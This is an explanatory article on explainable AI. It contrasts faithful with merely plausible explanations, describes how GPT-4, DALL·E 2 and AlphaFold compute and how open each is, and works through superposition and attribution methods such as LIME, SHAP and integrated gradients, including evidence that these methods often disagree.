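# Explainable AI for large deep-learning systems, and the missing standard for judging explanations

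## What explainable AI is and why trained networks are hard to read

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods for explaining why a trained AI model produced a given output. The output may be a sentence, a picture or the predicted shape of a protein, and the explanation may be a heat map over the input, an account of what happened inside the network, or a paragraph of prose. Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that people apply them after training to models that were not designed to be readable. A smaller line of work builds models simple enough to read directly, such as short decision trees.

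The idea of explainable AI is older than the label, which spread after 2016. That year DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a programme on the subject, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which many read as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who are critics of the field, recount this history in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They point out that researchers still disagree about whether "explainable" and "interpretable" mean the same thing, whom explanations are for and how to measure success. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, lists the lack of standardised evaluation among the main obstacles. Without a standard, researchers have no agreed way to decide which of two explanations of the same output is true.

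That problem depends on the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. An explanation can easily have one without the other. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. If such a model labels a photograph "fish", an explanation that points to the fins and scales is plausible but unfaithful. The faithful explanation points to the fingers, which looks like a mistake, so a person judging by eye would choose the wrong one. Painting out the fingers and running the model again would be a better test.

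Afroogh and colleagues argue that any post-hoc explanation of a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. If a simpler model explained the original perfectly, they reason, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining. The argument is sound for explanations meant to reproduce the whole model, but it is weaker against partial ones. "The label depends on the fingers" leaves out nearly everything the network computed, yet an experiment can show whether it is true of this photograph. The argument does establish that explanations are normally incomplete, and that whoever supplies one has the burden of showing it is faithful.

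A faithful explanation explains the model, not the world. It may show why AlphaFold predicted a certain fold for a protein without showing why the protein folds that way.

### How the three systems compute

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes it as a Transformer, the usual design for language models. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token in documents, then adjusted it using people's judgements of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A Transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers rewrites. In each layer, attention lets a token's list draw on the lists of earlier tokens. The network uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it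 to the text and runs the network again. Explaining why GPT-4 gave an answer therefore means explaining perhaps several hundred predictions, each of which depends on the ones before it.

DALL·E 2 makes pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Engineers train this kind of network, called a diffusion model, by adding random noise to images and having it predict what lies underneath. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, divided the work between two networks. The prior turns the caption into an image embedding, a list of numbers like the one that CLIP, an earlier OpenAI network for matching pictures with captions, would compute for a fitting picture. The decoder uses that embedding to guide the removal of noise and produces an image 64 pixels a side, which two further diffusion models enlarge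 to 256 and then 1,024. With *y* for the caption, *z* for the embedding and *x* for the image, the chain is P(*x*|*y*) = P(*x*|*z*,*y*) · P(*z*|*y*). During training, the team blanked out the embedding in 10 per cent of cases and the caption in 50 per cent, so that the decoder can also work without them. At each step of generation, the system compares the guided and unguided predictions and pushes the image further towards the guided one. DALL·E 3, from 2023, also turns noise into an image under guidance from text. Because the starting noise is random, one caption yields many different pictures, and the noise is part of the reason each picture looks as it does.

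AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, or residues. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which first searches a database for related proteins and aligns their sequences with the target's. Positions that mutate together across these proteins are often close together in the folded protein. The network keeps two tables. The sequence representation has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue, and the pairwise representation has an entry for every pair of residues. A stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, refines both tables, using each to update the other in every block. Some updates work on triangles of residues, because the distances between three points must satisfy the triangle inequality for the pairs to fit together in one structure.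 A structure module then places the residues in space, starting with all of them at the origin, and works out the positions of the atoms. The result goes back through the network for further rounds.

AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) presented in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, also handles DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. It gives the related sequences a much smaller role, passes all information through the pairwise representation, and replaces the structure module with a diffusion model that turns random noise into atom coordinates. Its predicted structures therefore depend on a random start, as DALL·E pictures do. For most of their results, Abramson and colleagues generated 25 candidates, five from each of five random seeds, and kept the one with the highest predicted confidence.

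### What outsiders can inspect

The most obvious obstacle to explaining these systems is that their owners do not release them in full. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI names the type of network and says that the training text came from public and licensed sources. It withholds the model's size, the hardware and computing power, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI published the design of DALL·E 2 in detail. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, puts the training set at roughly 650 million image-caption pairs. OpenAI released neither those pairs nor the trained weights, which are the numbers that determine a network's behavior, and it has disclosed less about DALL·E 3.

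AlphaFold 2 is at the other extreme. Jumper and colleagues published the full architecture and training procedure, released the code, and took all their input data from public sources, mainly the Protein Data Bank, the shared archive of experimentally determined structures. NVIDIA's *deepmind / alphafold2* page lists the licences as Apache 2.0 for the code and CC BY 4.0 for the weights, both of which permit commercial use.

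Its successors are more accurate but less open. AlphaFold 3 appeared in May 2024 with pseudocode and a free server for non-commercial use. The code for running the model followed in November, as Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) announced in an *Addendum*. Google releases the weights only on application, for non-commercial use and at its "sole discretion", according to the request form for *AlphaFold 3*. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that DeepMind launched, announced IsoDDE, a proprietary system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest part of a benchmark for proteins bound to small molecules.

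| System | Architecture | Code | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Type only; size withheld | Withheld | Withheld | General description only |
| DALL·E 2 | Published | Withheld | Withheld | Size known; data withheld |
| AlphaFold 2 | Published in full | Open source | Open | Public databases |
| AlphaFold 3 | Published, with pseudocode | For running the model, non-commercial | On request, non-commercial | Public structures released up to 30 September 2021, plus earlier models' predictions |
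| IsoDDE | Proprietary | Proprietary | Proprietary | Proprietary |

Access to a model can also end. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company removed DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its API, the interface through which other software calls its models, on 12 May 2026. It set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the last GPT-4 versions, including GPT-4 Turbo, and by 18 November they were no longer on its list of pending shutdowns. Newer models had long since superseded GPT-4 by then. GPT Image 2, which OpenAI first recommended as a replacement for DALL·E, is due to close in February 2027. Ordinary customers can therefore no longer check an explanation of a GPT-4 answer from 2024 in the obvious way, by running the model again on a changed prompt.

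DeepMind has dispersed the AlphaFold team. Mary Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026) that some members had left the company, including John Jumper, who went to Anthropic, while others had moved to Isomorphic Labs or to different projects at Google, many of them more than a year earlier. The public prediction database and server are still running. Thousands of laboratories can hold their own copy of AlphaFold 2, so experiments on that model will remain repeatable whatever DeepMind does.

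### Parameters to which nobody gave a meaning

AlphaFold 2 is hard to read even though its parameters are public. Anyone can download it and follow every multiplication from sequence to structure, and still not know why it predicted that structure. In conventional software, a programmer who has written a rule for hydrogen bonds can point to the lines that contain it. Jumper and colleagues wrote no such rule, but they observe that AlphaFold builds hydrogen bonds effectively without any scoring function for them, an ability the network acquired in training.

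Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called parameters, or weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The parameters start out random, and training corrects them in small steps. The network processes an example, a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the right answer, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. AlphaFold 2 processed about 10 million samples in this way. Nobody decides what a particular parameter stands for. Because the loss measures only the output, little steers the network towards a procedure that a person would recognise.

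Sharkey and colleagues write that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In one example, researchers trained a small Transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, instead of adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. It would have been plausible but wrong to explain the network's correct answers by saying that it adds the way people do.

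Developers can forecast how well a model will perform without any of this understanding. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss by fitting the curve *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c* to much smaller models, where *C* is the amount of computation. The curve gives the average error to expect from a given amount of computation, but it contains no information about why the model answered a particular question as it did.

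### Several concepts in the same numbers

Even with access to a network's weights, it can be hard to tell what the numbers inside it represent. For example, Ramesh and colleagues took a photograph of an apple with a piece of text reading "iPod" laid over it. When they used CLIP as a classifier, it gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98 per cent and "Granny Smith" 0.02 per cent. But when they had DALL·E 2's decoder generate pictures from the same image embedding, it drew apples with high probability and never an iPod. The embedding contained information about the apple that was barely reflected in the classifier's answer.

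A network would be much easier to read if each unit stood for one concept, but often a concept is spread over many units, or a unit serves several concepts. Researchers call a unit that serves several concepts polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads, the larger components that carry out attention, are also polysemantic, and that some representations may extend across several layers.

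The leading explanation for this is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Such an internal feature, as distinct from a part of the input, is a direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Take a layer with only two units, and let it represent city names, dates and program code as arrows of length 1, each 120 degrees from the others:

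- city = (1, 0)
- date = (−0.5, 0.87)
- code = (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how strongly a concept is present, the next layer multiplies the activation by that concept's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products. For two different arrows the result is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5, so each concept interferes with the other two by that amount. If the input contains only a city name, the read-outs are 1 for city and −0.5 for both date and code. Networks commonly pass such values through a function called a ReLU, which removes the interference by replacing negative numbers with zero. The scheme begins to fail when more than one concept is present.

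| Present in the input | Activation | Read-out (city, date, code) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| City and date | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two of the concepts appear together, each registers at half strength, and when all three appear, they cancel out. The arrangement is worthwhile only if the concepts seldom coincide. If each appeared independently in half of all inputs, two or more would appear together half the time. If each appeared in one input out of twenty, this would happen in about 0.7 per cent of inputs, a small drawback compared with the benefit of representing a third concept in a space that has room for only two at right angles.

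An investigator who examined this layer unit by unit would find it confusing. The first unit responds to all three concepts, positively to city names and negatively to dates and code. The second does not respond to city names and responds to dates and code with opposite signs. The concept "date" is represented only by a combination of both units. The investigator also cannot always recover the concepts from the activation, because city and date, each at strength 1, produce the same two numbers as city and date, each at strength 2, combined with code at strength 1.

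Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present together, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A layer with thousands of units could therefore in principle hold an enormous number of concepts with much less interference than −0.5.

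Researchers are less certain that large networks are organised like this. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how far their results carry over. In January 2025, more than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still treated superposition as a hypothesis that might be fundamentally right or merely useful, and researchers continue to dispute how tangled the neurons of language models are. The small networks prove that superposition can happen and explain when its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, but they cannot show how much of it there is in GPT-4. Even if researchers untangled a network perfectly, they might be unable to name some of the directions they found. Elhage and colleagues remark that if AlphaFold has found some chemical structure that helps it predict folding, people might not at first understand what it is.

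### Four questions and the access each one needs

The question "Why did the model do that?" can mean at least four things, and which of them an outsider can hope to answer depends on how closed the system is.

An explanation of which inputs mattered is usually an attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The parts might be the words of a prompt to GPT-4 or the related sequences given to AlphaFold. The simplest methods remove or alter a part, run the model again and compare the outputs. They require only the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, though they work better if the owner also reveals the model's probabilities. Other methods trace the output's sensitivity back through the network, which requires access to the weights.

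Asking what change to the input would alter the output is more practical, and the answer is often what matters to the person affected. Someone refused a loan by an automated system may care less about how it weighted income and debt than about the smallest change that would have led to approval. This method also needs only query access, but the search can take a great many queries. With DALL·E or AlphaFold 3, the investigator must also hold the random noise fixed, because otherwise a difference between two outputs may come entirely from the noise.

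To find out what happened inside the network, an investigator needs the weights, a record of the activations, and preferably a way to change an activation while the model runs and observe the effect. Outsiders have all of this for AlphaFold 2 and, on Google's terms, for AlphaFold 3. Only OpenAI has ever had it for GPT-4.

The most demanding of the four questions is which training data mattered. Answering it requires the training data and either the weights or the resources to retrain the model without the suspected examples. Influence functions, a family of mathematical approximations, avoid retraining by estimating the effect of removing an example, but they still require the data and the weights. Outsiders therefore can't answer the question for GPT-4, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its dataset. For AlphaFold 2, the databases are public and the training procedure is published. AlphaFold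 3 falls between the two. Its experimental structures are public, but the code DeepMind released runs the trained model and can't train a new one.

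## Finding which parts of the input mattered

Most attribution methods compare the model's outputs when different parts of the input are present or absent. The part a method ranks as most important can depend on which comparisons it makes and how it weights them.

Take a classifier that reads three words, A, B and C, and returns a score between 0 and 1. These are its scores for every set of words kept:

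| Words kept | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

A and B are largely redundant, as "refund" and "reimbursement" might be for a complaint classifier. Either one alone raises the score from 0.10 to 0.65, but adding the other brings it only to 0.70. C adds 0.20 whatever else is present.

### Removing one part at a time

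Leave-one-out removal is the simplest attribution. For each part *i* of an input *x*, it takes the model's output on the full input minus its output with that part gone, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*):

- A: 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05
- B: 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05
- C: 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20

Deleting one part at a time takes *n* + 1 model calls for an input with *n* parts and requires access only to the output score. It measures exactly how much each deletion changes the score, which for A in this text is a drop of 0.05. But it is misleading as a measure of importance. Either A or B can keep the score high when the other is missing, so both look negligible, even though removing them together lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.30.

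### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which removes parts in random combinations. It works in four steps:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed, and run the model on all of them.
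3. Weight each copy *z* by its closeness to the original, π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model *g*, with one coefficient per part, that minimises the weighted squared error Σ π(*z*)·(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))². A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short.

The coefficients are the attribution. They define a weighted sum that is meant to approximate the model's behavior close to this input. LIME needs only the model's outputs, but it needs many of them. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in one timing test, and they took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network.

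LIME can reveal that a classifier relies on a quirk of its dataset, even when its accuracy is high. One classifier told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data, but LIME traced its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

LIME's weakness is that its coefficients depend on how the samples are weighted. With three words, *g* can be fitted to all eight sets. If every set counts equally, the coefficients are 0.30 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.20 for C. If each missing word cuts a set's weight to a tenth, A and B fall to about 0.10 while C stays at 0.20. The user can therefore get either ranking by changing σ, which has no generally correct value. Sampling adds more variation, since a fresh batch of random copies can yield different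 coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The fitting error on the samples gives some warning of this, so anyone judging a LIME explanation should ask for it.

### Shapley values: averaging over every order

The equal-weight fit above has another defect. Its constant term is 0.225, so it predicts 0.225 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 1.025 for the full text, when the true score is 0.90. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which rules out such mismatches. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Add the parts one at a time, record how much the output changes when each part joins, and average over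 every possible order. For *n* parts, with *v*(*S*) as the score when only the set *S* is present:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*. For A, the calculation is:

| Already present | Weight | Score without A | Score with A | Gain |
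|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| B | 1/6 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

A's weighted gains add up to its value, 0.183 + 0.008 + 0.092 + 0.017 = 0.30. B has the same value by symmetry. C gains 0.20 in every row of its table, so its value is 0.20. The three values add up to 0.80, the difference between the empty score of 0.10 and the full score of 0.90.

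This reverses the leave-one-out ranking, in which C came first. Leave-one-out measures A only when B is present to make up for its removal. The Shapley value also includes the half of all orders in which A is added before B and is credited with the full 0.55. Both calculations are correct. Leave-one-out is the one to use for finding out what deleting one word would do, but Shapley values may be preferable for dividing the whole score among the words.

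Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties: the parts' values add up to the output, a missing part gets zero, and a part's value never falls when the model changes to rely on that part as much or more in every context. The proof is a reason to choose Shapley values only for people who want those properties, and someone planning an edit may not care whether the values add up to the output.

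Calculating Shapley values exactly for n words takes 2ⁿ model scores, which is 8 for three words but 1,048,576 for twenty. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, scores only a sample of the word sets and fits a linear model as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Like LIME, it needs only the model's outputs.

### Integrated gradients: following a path from nothing

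Anyone with access to the weights can use the gradient, which takes less computation. It measures how fast the output changes as each input number changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives it for all the inputs at once. But the gradient can miss a part of the input that clearly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

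Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline *x*′, a reference input such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input. It collects the gradient at each point along the way:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the flat-function example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input's distance of 2 from the baseline gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to the output minus the baseline's output, a property called completeness. Software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, though Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

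The eight scores for A, B and C are not enough to determine what this method would give, because the path runs through inputs in which each word is only partly present. Suppose the network's score for those inputs is 0.10 + 0.55*a* + 0.55*b* − 0.50*ab* + 0.20*c*, which matches all eight scores. At the full text, the gradient for A is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05, which equals the leave-one-out value. Along the path, *b* averages one half, so A gets 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30, which equals the Shapley value. A different network could match the same eight scores and give different results.

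Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also assign credit very differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half the credit because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". They argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to satisfy certain reasonable conditions, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave new sets of conditions under which it is the only such method.

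### Choosing what counts as absent

All these methods need a way to represent a missing part of the input. LIME greys out patches of an image, SHAP fills the gap with values from other data, and a person testing a prompt might delete a sentence or replace it with a neutral one. How the missing part is represented affects the result, sometimes more than the choice of method does.

Integrated gradients multiplies by (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ), the difference between the input and the baseline, so any pixel that matches the baseline gets a score of exactly zero. A penguin's black feathers therefore can't receive any credit against a black baseline, however much the network relies on them, though they could against a white one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the network scores near zero and that carries no signal, but they note that both a black image and random noise qualify. For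 text they use a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any words.

Shapley values also depend on the score of the empty input. Suppose the three-word classifier gave a blank text 0.70 instead of 0.10, with the other seven scores unchanged. Each Shapley value would fall by 0.20, a third of the increase, leaving A and B at 0.10 and C at 0.00. C would look irrelevant, although it still adds 0.20 to any text that contains another word. Leave-one-out scores would not change, because they never use the blank text.

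*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes a subtler problem that arises when inputs are correlated. An absent value can be filled in by drawing from the data at large or from cases that match the values still present. The two methods agree only if the inputs are independent. For example, a model might output its first input, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ignore its second, which is always a copy of the first. When both are 1, drawing from the data at large gives the first input an attribution of 0.50 and the second 0. Drawing from matching cases gives each 0.25, because knowing the second reveals the first. The first result is faithful to what the model did, since the model never uses the second input. But it requires running the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 1 paired with a 0. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with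 matching cases, then suggest assuming independence to make the calculation practical. Two people who both report "SHAP values" may therefore have calculated different things.

### Attention maps

A Transformer's attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. Shown as a heat map over the prompt, they look like an attribution. The model computes them as it runs, so obtaining them requires access to its internals but no extra runs.

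Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention shows which words mattered in recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word. If it does, it should agree with other measures of importance. On film reviews, its rank correlation averaged about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged, and usually found them. For example, one network gave a review a score of 0.01, meaning strongly negative, while attending mainly to "waste", and the score stayed at 0.01 when they moved the attention to "was".

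Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but disputed their search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without the network that normally computes them, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Finding an alternative explanation also does not make the original one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention hardly mattered on some of the tasks. On a news dataset, fixing it to be equal for all words lowered the accuracy score only from 0.964 to 0.960. On other tasks, attention did carry information. A simpler network that read each word in isolation scored 0.753 on a diabetes task when given the original network's attention weights, against 0.404 with equal weights.

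Modern language models have many attention heads in many layers, and a common shortcut is to average their attention weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, report that averaging works for some models and fails badly for others. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head instead. They removed random parts of the prompt 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, recorded the effect on the answer's probability, and fitted the coefficients to predict that effect. This takes about 64,000 runs, once per model. Afterwards, attributing a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, and the results are about as good as those from a LIME-style fit that needs dozens of runs or more for every example. The team used removals both to train AT2 and to test it, so the result shows that attention can predict the effect of removal, and any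 fault in removal as a measure of importance also applies to AT2.

### Long prompts and long answers

The classifier in the example returns one number, but a language model returns a text, so the investigator must first decide what number to explain. The usual choice is the log-probability of the answer the model gave. For an answer *Y* with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, and a prompt *X*, it is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

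log *p*(*Y*|*X*) = Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *X*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Running the model once on the prompt followed by the finished answer gives all of these terms. The investigator can sum them over the whole answer or over one sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat each sentence as a separate target, which makes sense because different sentences often depend on different parts of the prompt.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, extends Shapley values to every token of an answer. This produces a table with a row for each part of the input and a column for each output token. Each run with some parts hidden provides a value at every position in the answer, so the method does not need a separate set of runs for each token. However, the calculation always keeps the earlier part of the answer visible. If a sentence in the prompt led the model to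 write "Paris", and "France" followed from "Paris", the prompt sentence may get little credit for "France".

Long prompts take many runs to explain. For a 4,000-word prompt, leave-one-out needs 4,001 runs by word, or about 201 by sentence if sentences average 20 words. Exact Shapley values for 200 sentences would take 2²⁰⁰ scores, a 61-digit number, so they can only be estimated by sampling. Long documents also repeat information. If a contract states a deadline twice, removing either statement may not change the output, in which case leave-one-out will score both near zero, as it did A and B.

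| Method | What the number claims | Access | Runs for *n* parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Effect of removing this part alone | Output scores | *n* + 1 |
| LIME | Weight in a linear approximation nearby | Output scores | Hundreds or thousands |
| Shapley values | Average effect over all orders of adding parts | Output scores | 2ⁿ, or hundreds to thousands if sampled |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change along a straight path from the baseline | Weights | 20 to 1,000 gradient steps per target |
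| Average attention | How much the network drew on this part | Attention weights | None beyond the original |
| AT2 | Predicted effect of removal | Attention weights | About 64,000 once, then less than one |

Many commercial models return text without probabilities, but an investigator can still change the prompt and compare the answers. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) does this to estimate how components of a prompt affect performance. If the model picks its words at random, the same prompt can produce different answers, so the investigator has to run each version several times.

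In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) explain a model's answers without querying the model during the explanation. They collect prompts and answers from the target model and train a separate network to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones. They then train a small interpreter to select prompt sentences that together still fit a chosen sentence of the answer, while the remaining sentences do not. They tested the method on three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which they treated as closed, and report attribution quality competitive with other methods.

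This method is attractive for models that are no longer available. Someone with a large archive of GPT-4 conversations could in principle still train such an interpreter, because querying the live model again during training is optional. But the interpreter learns which sentences tend to occur together, and a prompt sentence can match an answer in topic without having influenced it. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational rather than causal. Deleting the sentence and running the prompt again would test the attribution, but this is no longer possible with GPT-4.

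### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much popular explanation methods differ on real data. They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs, so the researchers measured agreement on each. They compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

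The models predicted criminal risk scores from 7 inputs, credit risk from 20, the topic of news sentences, and the object in a photograph. For the criminal risk network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning they ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news sentences, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both worked on the same large patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which work on single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The size of the image parts being scored can evidently matter as much as the method. The networks were small by present standards, and the study did not include a large language model.

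Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half of them academics, and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of disagreements. They commonly cited a method's theory or publication date, or said that an explanation matched their intuition, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model. The paper also reports that 86 per cent of practitioners resolve disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or not at all, but this figure is based on only 14 people.

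Later work has not removed the problem. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on a Transformer that classifies film reviews. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, did best overall on the tests of faithfulness. SHAP best matched the phrases that people had marked as reasons, so a user choosing by eye would have picked it instead. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that the methods agree more. This makes the explanations somewhat less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

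Some of the disagreement arises because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, whichever method is used to explain them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair) at once. If inputs A and B nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a model that relies on A and another a model that relies on B. A ranking faithful to each model must then change between them, unless it leaves A and B unranked relative to each other. This problem does not arise for a single fixed model, but a company that retrains its model every month may find that its explanations change when its predictions hardly do.

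### What an attribution cannot reveal

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if the input changed, but for a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, these predictions can be no better than guessing. For example, a positive attribution for income in a loan decision may not mean that a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves this limitation.

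Suppose a model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an applicant's value of 1, and scores them 0 and 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.5, the difference between the scores, whatever the model does in between. One model's score might rise steadily from 0 to 0.5 and keep rising beyond the applicant's value. Another's might climb to 0.8 and then fall, passing through 0.5 at the applicant's value. Both models give the input the same attribution, but a small increase in it would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second.

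The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Suppose a user uses a rule to decide from the attributions which of two behaviours the model has near the input, such as "rising" or "falling". For any such rule, the worst-case chance of being right when the model is rising and the worst-case chance when it is falling add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

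The result rests on two main assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously around its current value, with a baseline that reaches outside that neighbourhood. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple bends further away, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Because the guarantee concerns the worst case, it does not imply that SHAP misleads on every trained network. It concerns what a user can infer from one method's attributions, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as showing that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

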